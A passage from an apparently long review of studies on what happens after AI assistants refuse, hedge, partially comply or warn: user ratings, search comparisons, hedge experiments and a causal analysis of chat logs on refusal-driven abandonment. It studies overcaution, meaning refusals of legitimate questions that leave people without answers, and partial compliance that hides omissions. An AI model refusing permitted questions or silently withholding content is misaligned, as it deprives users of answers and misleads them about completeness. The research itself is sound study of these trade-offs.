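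The two larger experiments give different impressions of whether people would come back. Zheng and colleagues found that willingness to use a chatbot again fell by almost three points out of seven immediately after a bare refusal. Nahar and colleagues asked people to evaluate the system overall after all 18 replies, including whether they intended to use it in future, and scores did not differ reliably between groups. The annoyance may fade once other replies have been useful, or people may judge a system mostly by its answers. Neither team recorded whether anyone came back, so the effect on future questions is still unknown.

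### When the assistant doesn't mention the omission

Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers use partial compliance to keep users engaged without giving out risky details. They also found that models rarely use it, and that reward models, which score replies during training, often rank it last. If developers followed the advice, there would be fewer open refusals and satisfaction would probably rise, but it is less clear what would happen to the users' questions.

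People who don't notice what a partially compliant reply omits may stop looking, so the reply they like best could also lead to more lost inquiry. This inference is untested, because no experiment described here compared the number of searches after partial compliance and after an open refusal.

The ratings offer some support for this. Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, even though partial compliance hides that something was left out. Many people apparently did not realize that the chatbot had left something out, or did not think of vagueness as concealment.

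Other ratings suggest that people noticed a difference. On a seven-point scale of how far the chatbot had done what they asked, they rated partial compliance 1.34 points below a full answer and a bare refusal 4.18 points below. A person who finds an answer thin may search for a better one without suspecting that the assistant withheld anything. A general answer can also make searching easier by supplying the right terms, and sometimes it is all the person needs.

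How these effects balance depends on two quantities. Let *g* be the share of people for whom the general answer is enough, and *n* the share of the rest who notice that they still lack something. Let *s* be the chance of reaching an adequate answer after an open refusal, and suppose that people who notice the gap then do equally well. The share who end up with an adequate answer after partial compliance is:

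g + (1 − g) × n × s

Partial compliance does better than an open refusal when this exceeds *s*, which happens when *g* is greater than s(1 − n) / (1 − ns). With the invented substitution rate of 65% used earlier, the general answer has to satisfy the following share of people just to break even:

| Share of the rest who notice the gap | Share the general answer must satisfy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
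| 80% | 27% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 0% | 65% |

If the person asking about paracetamol is told only that it is safe when taken as directed, *g* is low because the reply gives no number. They will quite likely notice, since they asked for one. Someone who asks how to recognize a drug interaction is less likely to notice what is missing, because a general answer could list two of six warning signs and the reader would have no way of knowing there were more.

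An assistant could avoid much of the problem by giving the general answer and saying that it has left out specifics. That would be a partial refusal rather than partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues defined it. Their experiment did not include such a reply, so we don't know how much of the gain in satisfaction depends on not mentioning the omission.

Participants in the Nahar experiment rated false answers well above refusals, even though a false answer can also end a search and leaves the person with an error. Voters on Chatbot Arena also penalize refusals. A developer who trains a model on such judgements could reduce visible refusals while leaving more people with incomplete or wrong answers.

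### What people lose by searching instead

Participants in the rating experiments had little at stake, because they had not brought a question of their own and the survey continued whether or not they got an answer. The task also gave them no opportunity to use a search engine. The ratings therefore cannot be used to estimate the substitution rate.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in Britain, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Of these people, 1,147 took part in the comparison relevant here, between a chatbot and a web search. The other 1,711 used versions of the same chatbot with different instructions.

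The topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants first rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four. They then researched two topics chosen at random, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The two topics they did not research served as a comparison.

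Researching a topic increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones, about equally in the chatbot and search groups. In the team's statistical model, the effect of research was 0.26, and the difference between the two methods was 0.02 in the chatbot's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends beyond the ±0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as negligible, so the trial does not establish that the methods are equivalent. The chatbot's advantage could be as large as half the effect of research, or search could be somewhat better.

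The search group spent an average of 19.8 minutes on the two topics and the chatbot group 17.9, a difference of about one minute per topic. Someone who takes a refused political question to a search engine therefore probably loses a little time and little or no knowledge.

That estimate covers only people who do search. The trial assigned people to a search engine and paid them to use it, whereas a refused person has to decide whether the question is still worth the trouble. Suppose, with the figures from the earlier worked example, that 1,800 people are refused answers to legitimate questions and 85% would have succeeded with the assistant. If searching succeeds as often as the assistant would have, no questions are lost when everyone searches, 153 are lost when one in ten people gives up, and 765 are lost when half give up.

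The result may also not extend far beyond these topics. British newspapers and broadcasters cover immigration and climate policy constantly. In the team's separate national survey, 54% of respondents had used television to follow politics in the previous four weeks, while 9% had used chatbots. A question about an unusual combination of medicines has fewer good sources, and someone with little medical knowledge may struggle to choose between them.

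Chatbots and search engines have also changed since the trial. The chatbots in the trial mostly worked without web access, while current ones usually have it, which could widen the gap between an assistant and an unaided search. But search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison closer to one with traditional search. A person refused by one assistant today may unintentionally get an answer from another company's model by typing the question into a search box.

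### The missing experiment

An experiment that measured lost inquiry directly would need to start with people's own questions. For several weeks, participants could use an assistant provided by the researchers instead of their usual one. They would agree beforehand that it might sometimes decline to answer and that the researchers would record their searches and visits to other sites.

The researchers would then choose questions that are safe to answer but resemble those that assistants refuse, such as how to remove a stuck lock or whether two common medicines can be taken together. For each question, they would randomly give the person a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a referral or partial compliance. Refusing random everyday questions instead would measure the effect on people whom assistants seldom refuse. The experiment would have to exclude urgent medical questions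 and any sign of a crisis, and everyone should receive the full answer at the end.

Participants would be free to reword the question, open another assistant, phone a friend or drop the matter. Browsing records would show some of these choices, and participants could note the offline ones in a short diary.

Several days later, participants would take a test of what they knew about the subject of their question. Experts who did not know which reply each person had received would mark the answers as adequate or inadequate. The test should also include subjects the person never asked about. If it contained only refused questions, participants might work out its purpose and look up answers in preparation. Researchers would also need to follow up with people who left the study, because they might have left out of frustration with refusals.

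The difference in test results between people who got an answer and people who were refused one would estimate the last bracket of the lost-inquiry formula. The browsing records would help distinguish people who found an answer elsewhere from people who stopped looking. Comparing partial compliance with open refusals would test the argument about undisclosed omissions, especially if the researchers asked people whether they thought their answer was complete.

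The number of people needed depends on how small a loss the researchers want to detect. If 85% of people given an answer and 65% of people refused one passed the test, about 70 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop from 85% to 80%, each group would need about 900. Both calculations assume one question per person. With five kinds of reply, detecting the smaller drop would take around 4,500 people, more than the three UK trials combined.

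To find out whether refusals discourage later questions, the researchers would have to randomize people as well as questions. One group would use an assistant that never refused eligible questions, and another would meet occasional refusals. The researchers would then count how many questions each group asked any assistant or search engine over the following weeks. Neither version of the experiment would measure how much refusals deter harmful inquiry, because the researchers would answer only questions they considered safe and could not ethically recruit people who intended harm.

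A cheaper first step would be to add a third group to Luettgau and colleagues' design. People in this group would ask a chatbot assigned questions, some of which it would refuse to answer. They could use a search engine if they wished, and would be paid the same if they stopped early. People would still be less persistent with assigned questions than with a real toothache. But the trial would record how many people search after a refusal and what they know afterwards, which the three rating experiments did not.

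## Experiments with hedges, warnings and disclaimers

A hedged answer counts as an answer in a refusal audit, but the hedge can still affect what the person ends up knowing. Someone who reads "Up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, but I'm not a doctor" might check the leaflet, distrust the correct figure and guess, or ignore the disclaimer. Several researchers who study hedges let participants open other websites, and some recorded the visits. Participants in the refusal experiments had no chance to look elsewhere before the survey continued.

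*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured skepticism (what people believe about an answer), verification (whether they search for another source) or reliance (whether they accept the answer). A hedge can change one of these without changing the others, so measuring one does not show whether the others changed.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

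Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions, and a fourth group had no AI. One of the three groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers carried a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could also use any other source.

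First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. The hedges also led people to give more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong ones. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Hedging could still help because the system was no more accurate than a coin flip, and people who could do better gained by ignoring its answers. With an assistant that is right nine times out of ten, the same loss of confidence would mostly affect correct answers.

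### Showing more detail about the uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar task to test whether more detailed hedges work better. Its 192 participants, nearly all with university degrees, answered eight medical questions with help from replies GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half of the replies were wrong. Every reply came with links, and the page also had a Google search panel.

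A quarter of the participants were shown no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole reply. The third group saw a diagram that split the reply into a central claim and the points for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the reply with its less certain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
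|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of claims | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers without changing how often they agreed.

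The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group that saw no uncertainty. They were also less likely to click the links, at a reported rate of 31.8% compared with 55.7%. The size of this second drop is doubtful, because the paper also gives the diagram group's click rates as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average to 31.8%.

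The drop in searching looks less worrying when right and wrong AI answers are separated. With the diagram, people searched on 15.7% of questions when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. The second figure is close to the overall rate in the group without a display, where searching did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. Most of the searches people skipped therefore seem to have been about correct answers, which may be why accuracy held up. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. One participant said they did not check because the tool had summarized "all key information."

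The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores. The scores were often overconfident, and better ones might have produced different behaviour.

### The cost of a misplaced hedge

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured what happens when an AI hedges a correct answer. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person can see a target pattern and an AI has 24 similar-looking pieces. The person describes the piece to place, such as "the pink spiral". The AI picks one and reports back, but the person cannot see which piece it chose.

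The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in Britain and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions, so only about 42 people saw each version. The AI had chosen the right piece in only 36% of the moves.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
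| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A plain description of the chosen piece made them much better at telling the two apart, because they could compare it with their instruction.

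In the third version, the researchers used the correct solution to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. The hedged moves were accepted 34% of the time, compared with 59% for the same moves without a hedge. No real assistant could hedge this accurately, because that would require identifying which of its answers were wrong.

The fourth version placed hedges using a measure of the AI's own uncertainty instead, which put them on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong moves was 41% with a hedge and 57% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the correct moves was 49% with a hedge and 87% without. This drop is large but comes from very few moves, and the researchers reported it only as a description of their sample.

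Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the AI's hedges did about as much harm as good. If one person judged all 42 hedged moves, the hedges would stop them from accepting about five wrong moves and about five correct ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, hedging does more good than harm only when more than about 70% of the hedged moves are wrong. Here 69% were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% expected if the AI had hedged at random.

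An assistant that is usually right would do much worse if it placed hedges at random. If 90% of its answers were correct and people reacted as they did in the puzzle, 100 hedges would lead people to reject fewer than two more wrong answers and 34 more correct ones.

Participants who turned down a correct move weren't always giving up on it, because they could ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. But they were judging recordings, and their choice didn't affect what happened next. The experiment therefore measured belief and intended acceptance, not whether a question would have led them back to the right piece.

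### Routine disclaimers and warnings

People may react much less to a disclaimer that appears on every answer. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer on the AI passages stated that the information "may be inaccurate or incomplete."

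Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a five-point scale. The averages ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with a bold one, and the differences could be due to chance. Even participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence above the middle of the scale, so the question was probably a poor measure.

In written comments, some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. A disclaimer could therefore make an answer more believable for some readers, but there are too few comments to tell how common this reaction is. Todkar did not measure whether anyone looked for another source.

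*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings in people's own conversations. For two weeks, 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude ran a browser extension that had another company's model check each reply for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The model flagged about 44% of replies, mostly for minor concerns. The extension hid these warnings in the first week and showed them in the second. Unlike hedges, the warnings came from a different model than the one that wrote the answer.

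The researchers then counted how often people used their next message after a flagged reply to ask for a source, check a fact, or challenge or correct the chatbot. People did one of these after 8.7% of flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%. Most people continued with the task or changed the subject.

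The study paid participants extra to rate at least 25 warnings, so they had good reason to notice them. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. This awareness did not reliably change their next message, though the logs would not show whether anyone checked the answer in another browser tab.

Participants reported less checking of every kind in the week with visible warnings than in the week before, although only the drop in looking for other viewpoints was statistically reliable. But two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 said they verified answers more than they had before it, and two said they verified them less. The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes may have happened without the warnings.

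One explanation for the dip is that people relied on the tool to do the checking while they had it. "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check," one participant wrote. Another felt more comfortable trusting replies that the tool had not flagged. If that reaction is common, a warning system can discourage people from checking for the errors it misses. The same problem may have occurred in the puzzle experiment. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% when they saw no hedges at all, although this difference too could be chance.

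### Who checks an answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded fact-checking more directly than the other experiments did. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each and was wrong half the time. Its tone was neutral for some participants and warm for others, with emojis and openings like "Amazing question!" The page had a search button, and a browser extension recorded which sites people visited.

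Most people were consistent in whether they checked, with 82 visiting a non-AI website on all six questions and 63 never doing so. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. In the statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 93% lower odds of visiting a non-AI website. People with high trust were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

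Yazan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who had looked up the answers and found three chatbot mistakes might have reported low trust because of those mistakes. The finding that checking is largely a personal habit doesn't depend on the trust questions, because it comes from the browsing records.

The warm style did not affect how much people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Friendly wording might therefore offset a hedge in the same reply, though the experiment did not test the two together.

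Visiting other AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, predicted more correct answers, but visiting ordinary websites did not. This is weak evidence that people should check one AI with another, because a given person did no better on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual. People who generally used more AI sources did get more answers right, but that may be because of the kind of person who consults several AI tools.

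The questions also put web search at a disadvantage. The researchers picked topics on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a person who searched could easily find a page that supported the error. In the British trials of political questions, where good sources were easy to find, people who used a search engine learned about as much as people who used a chatbot.

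### When doubt leads to a search

These experiments provide little evidence that hedges make people search more. None of the three displays in the medical experiment increased searching, and warnings in everyday chats barely changed the next message. Yazan and colleagues cite the experiment by Kim and colleagues as evidence that an AI's uncertainty does not prompt people to look for more information. They also note that participants with access to the AI checked less and got fewer answers right than those without it. Having an answer may reduce searching more than a hedge increases it. If so, people could be more likely to search after an open refusal than after a hedged answer, although no experiment here compared the two.

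Hedges have a clearer effect on belief, but lower confidence doesn't always lead people to reject an answer. In the medical experiment, the diagram made people less sure of themselves, but they agreed with the AI as often as before. Acceptance fell most in the puzzle, where the hedges were attached to wrong moves and participants also had a precise description to compare with their instruction.

Differences between studies suggest that a hedge is most likely to start a search when the person already tends to check, the hedge points to something specific, and another source is close at hand. In the medical experiment, a participant who saw a score of around 50% reported having "to really dig" to check the reply. By contrast, the safety warnings described a problem but did not appear beside other sources, as a warning above a page of search results does. A hedge seems more likely to end a search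 when people take it as a sign that the reply has already been checked, or when they have learned to treat the absence of a hedge as approval. No one has varied these conditions in a single experiment.

Researchers cannot count the inquiry lost to hedges from these experiments, because the experiments report rejection and searching separately. They would need to identify the people who rejected a correct answer and check whether those people later found it elsewhere.

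A rough calculation still suggests that hedging a correct answer leaves fewer people without it than refusing to give it. Suppose a hedge makes an extra 38% of people reject a correct answer, as in the 13 puzzle moves, and 65% of them then find it again, the invented substitution rate used earlier. The hedge would leave about 13% of people without an answer, compared with 35% after a refusal. Refusing can be better when the assistant is wrong. In the medical experiment, people accepted about half of the wrong answers whether or not they were shown any uncertainty, and a refusal would have spared them those errors.

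## What chat logs show about the next message

Unlike the experiments on refusals, which gave people questions to ask, chat logs record people asking their own. The logs also show whether a person sent another message in the same conversation after a refusal. Kireyev's *RAW* (Refusal Aversion in the Wild) measures this most carefully. Refusal aversion here means the tendency to leave after a refusal.

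### Letting chance decide who gets a refusal

A language model draws each next piece of text at random from a set of likely candidates, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and grant the same request in another. If chance alone determines which conversations get a refusal, any average difference in what people do next is an effect of the refusal. Researchers can then measure that effect without deliberately refusing anyone's request.

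In WildChat, someone asked GPT-4 Turbo to imagine being a much more powerful AI and to say, yes or no, whether it would create a game that models everything about the Second World War. The same text, apart from one space, appears in two conversations from the same IP address in the same month. The person left the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. Since the wording was the same, chance is the most likely reason for the different replies.

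A weakness of this pair is that both conversations probably came from one person, who may have met the refusal, opened a new chat and pasted the question in again. The log would then show an abandoned conversation even though the person was still pursuing the question. Kireyev does not give the order of the two conversations. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs came from a single address, so some of the departures in the data may be retries in a new chat.

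### From pairs to an average

Exact duplicates are too rare to support an estimate for a whole model, so Kireyev extends the comparison to prompts that are merely similar. Three things describe each conversation:

- The treatment, T, is 1 if the assistant's first reply is a refusal and 0 if it is not. A language model labels the replies, with a second classifier as a backup.
- The outcome, Y, is 1 if the person then sends another message, which is the third in the conversation, and 0 if they do not. A blank message counts.
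- The covariates, X, are 1,025 numbers that describe the person's first message. Of these, 1,024 form an embedding, a numerical summary that places texts with similar meanings close together. The last is a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool.

The analysis includes only conversations with a risk score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there. It estimates the average effect of refusal on people who were refused, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]. This requires estimating Y(0), what those people would have done if the assistant had answered.

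The simplest way is to match each refused conversation with an answered one. Matching on the risk score alone produces some absurd pairs, such as a request for Python code to "destroy world" and an exam question about the facial nerve, which both scored about 0.012. Also requiring similar embeddings prevents such pairs but discards most of the data. For the model Vicuna-13b, it left 61 pairs from 537 refusals.

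Kireyev's main estimate instead uses every conversation in the risky pool. It relies on two predictions from the first message: m, the chance that the person would write again after an answer, and e, the chance that the assistant refuses. With N refused conversations, the effect is:

(1/N) × [sum over refused conversations of (Y − m) − sum over answered conversations of w × (Y − m)], where w = e / (1 − e)

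This is the version in the paper's worked example. The formula in its main text averages over all conversations, which would measure something slightly different.

The first sum measures how far refused people fell short of the prediction for an answered person. The second uses people who got an answer to correct errors in that prediction. An answered conversation has a weight of 1 if the chance of refusal was 50% and a weight of 9 if it was 90%, so the correction comes mostly from prompts that resemble the refused ones.

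Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because, in large samples, it is accurate if either of the two predictions is. If m is accurate, the errors among answered people average out to zero and the first sum is right. If e is accurate instead, the weighted errors among answered people match the error m makes for refused people, and the subtraction removes that error.

The paper works through the calculation for one fan-fiction request, for an episode based on the film *Encanto*. The identical request appears in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times. In one refused conversation, m was 0.293 and the person left, which adds −0.293 to the first sum. In the answered one, m was 0.371, w was about 0.99 and the person also left, which adds about +0.37 after the subtraction. Over all 36,410 conversations with that model, the average effect is a loss of 13.4 percentage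 points, although this pair alone would suggest that the refusal did no damage.

### Thirteen estimates

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in 19 combinations of model and traffic. Thirteen had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. The last column of the table shows the loss divided by the share of people who would have written again after an answer, a figure derived from the paper's analysis of labelling errors.

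| Model | Source of conversations | Effect on writing again (points) | 95% interval | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 32% |
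| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | unclear |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | unclear |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | unclear |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | unclear |
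| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | unclear |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | unclear |

Seven combinations show a statistically significant drop, of about 3 to 17 percentage points, in the share of refused people who wrote again. For the original GPT-4, about 17% wrote again after the refusal, while about 34% would have done so after an answer.

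The loss shrinks over the three GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but this is weak evidence of a real change between releases. The first and last differ by 7.6 points, give or take 12 by a rough calculation from their intervals. The people were also different, since the first sample dates from spring 2023 and the last from the first half of 2024.

A refusal from GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 in risky traffic. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on who is using the model. That is plausible, but the two samples differ less than their labels suggest. Even the general sample includes only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, and those prompts had a higher median score (0.18) than the ones in the risky sample (0.14). Neither estimate describes everyday questions about tenancy agreements or toothache.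 There was also less room for a drop in the risky sample, where only about 10% of refused users would have written again after an answer, compared with 18% in the general sample. The difference between the two estimates is 4.7 points, give or take about 5.

Fewer than 2% of the refused users in the GPT-4.1-mini sample would have written again after an answer, so there was almost nothing for a refusal to reduce. The result for that model is very precise, but it is weak evidence that people have stopped minding refusals. Many of these users may also have been automated jobs rather than people in conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) traced spikes in WildChat's later traffic to large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, which look like automated jobs, and therefore restricted its main analysis to conversations before September 2024. The GPT-4.1-mini sample falls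 after that cutoff, running from April to July 2025.

### Why the raw gap misleads

Koala-13b's gap shrinks from 21 points to 3 after adjustment because people who send risky prompts get more refusals and are also less likely to send another message, whatever reply they get.

An invented example shows how large the error in a raw comparison can be. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a story and 1,000 type something provocative to see what happens. The assistant refuses 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. Suppose also that refusals have no effect on whether people continue, and that 40% of the writers and 10% of the provokers send another message either way. Of the 700 people refused, 100 (14.3%) write again, compared with 400 (30.8%) of the 1,300 people answered. This gap of 16.5 points arises only because the assistant refuses more of the provokers, who were less likely to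 write again anyway.

The error can also go the other way. For GPT-4o-mini in risky traffic, refusals appear to raise the chance of another message by 2 points in the raw figures, but the adjusted estimate is a 4.9-point drop.

### What people write after a refusal

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model with a sizeable positive estimate, which would suggest that refusals kept people talking. Its interval includes zero, largely because the same people appear in the data many times. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different addresses, the estimate fell to +1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. The apparent gain therefore seems to come from persistent users who try again after a refusal.

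As a check, a language model classified the next message in every refused conversation that continued, across all 13 combinations, and in a sample of answered conversations that continued.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to get around the model's limits | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
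| Complains without trying again | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

These percentages leave out blank messages, which made up 13% of the messages after a refusal and under 1% of those after an answer. About 78% of the GPT-3.5 Turbo users who wrote something after a refusal were still pursuing the refused request, the same share as in the whole set. However, 41% of this group's messages after a refusal were blank, compared with at most 5.5% for any other combination. The case for persistence depends on those blanks and on the comparison between addresses.

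The table covers only people who sent another message after a refusal. Kireyev's counts add up to 22,242 refusals in the 13 combinations and 3,046 further messages, so about 86 of every 100 refusals ended the conversation. Nine led to another attempt at the same request, two to a blank message, and roughly one each to a new topic and a complaint.

### Leaving a conversation and losing an answer

Kireyev treats the estimated losses as a lower bound, because much of the activity after a refusal comes from users pressing the model again, not from satisfied use. This makes sense for a company that wants to keep its customers, but for someone interested in whether questions get answered, a retry is a good sign, or at least a sign that the person hasn't given up.

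The loss in points can also greatly understate or overstate how much inquiry was lost. Of every 100 people whom the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused, about 14 wrote again, and 27 or 28 would have done so after an answer, so the method attributes 13 departures to the refusal. If a refusal never causes anyone to stay, about 72 of the 100 would have left in either case, and they contribute nothing to the estimate. But an answer would have given many of them what they came for, and the refusal didn't. The number of lost answers could be several times 13 if none of them found anything elsewhere, or close to zero if everyone who left found a good answer on another site.

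Some of the departures are also what the developer wanted. The analysis selects prompts by risk score and doesn't separate legitimate ones from harmful ones, so it can't distinguish users who were deterred from harmful requests from users who gave up on legitimate questions, since neither group sends another message.

Nobody can get an answer later in the same conversation without sending another message, so at most 14 of every 100 refused people in these logs got one that way. In the earlier invented example, 40% of refused people retried and the substitution rate was 65%. If only 14% retry and three quarters of them succeed, 63% of those who don't retry would have to find an answer in a new chat or another source to reach the same rate. Legitimate askers may retry more often than this mix of users, but the logs provide no evidence that most recovery happens within the conversation.

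### How far the estimates can be trusted

The method assumes that nothing outside the covariates affects both the refusal and the person's next step. This is easier to accept here than in most studies of human decisions, because a person's mood or patience can affect the model's reply only through the text. The assumption could still fail if the reply depends on something in the wording that the embedding doesn't capture, such as tone. In the LMSYS data, people could also change how random the replies were, and nobody recorded their choices.

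Kireyev tests how strong such a hidden factor would need to be, using a sensitivity bound from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Two matched prompts may look equally likely to draw a refusal, but a hidden factor might make the odds of refusal two or three times as high for one of them. The bound is the smallest multiple at which the factor could explain away a statistically significant result. It exceeds 3, which Kireyev counts as strong, for six of the 13 combinations.

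The bound applies to the matched pairs, however, not to the main estimates. One of the six is GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, where matching on the risk score gives a loss of 13.1 points and the main method gives a loss of 1.0. A result that is robust to hidden factors can still be wrong because it left out an observed one. Three of the seven significant losses pass the test when pairs are matched on content as well as risk, which makes them the best supported in the study: the March 2023 GPT-4 (with a bound of 6.3), the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo (3.3) and GPT-4o in general traffic (3.2).

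The estimates also depend on which classifier labels the replies. The two classifiers agreed on 89% of replies overall, but the second labeled 82% of GPT-4o-mini's supposed refusals in general traffic as answers. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with the second classifier alone, the three GPT-4 estimates fell to between 6.8 and 13.8 points and remained significant, while the loss for Vicuna-13b shrank to 1.8 points and could be due to chance.

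Refusals also depend less on chance than the idea of a natural experiment suggests. Given one refused and one answered prompt from the WildChat samples, the fitted model could pick the refused one 88% to 95% of the time. Most refusals were therefore fairly predictable, and the cleanest comparisons come from borderline prompts. The method fails when a model refuses almost automatically. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and its estimated loss of 24.5 points has an interval 23 points wide, so Kireyev left it out of the main results. A filter that blocks the same words every time would be hard to study for the same reason. This design therefore cannot measure the effect of firm refusals, which may well reduce later inquiry the most.

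*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes a stronger design that measures the chance of refusal instead of guessing it. The analyst runs the same model on the logged prompt several more times and counts the refusals. Hidden features of the wording no longer matter, because the refusal rate already reflects them. Rerunning the prompt could correct errors in the fitted chance of refusal, which was only about 50% to 56% for the *Encanto* request even though the model refused it nine times in ten.

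Re-running requires the same model version, instructions and randomness setting as in the original conversation. A few repetitions are not enough when one kind of reply is rare, because a small error in a small probability becomes a large error in the weight. Re-running does not help with prompts the model always refuses, and it is impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn, which is a growing problem for logs from 2023 and 2024. The newest model in Kireyev's data dates from April 2025, so repeating the study on current assistants would require new logs.

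Those logs should also come from more typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing accounted for 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot ones. Experienced users may be better at rephrasing a question or finding somewhere else to ask it. Kireyev advises companies to run the method on their own logs instead of using these figures, at a labelling cost of about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

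### What a vote adds

Votes on Chatbot Arena record a different kind of user reaction. People enter their own prompts, then choose between two anonymous replies or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and applied it to 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite something the model cannot do.

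| Reply | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
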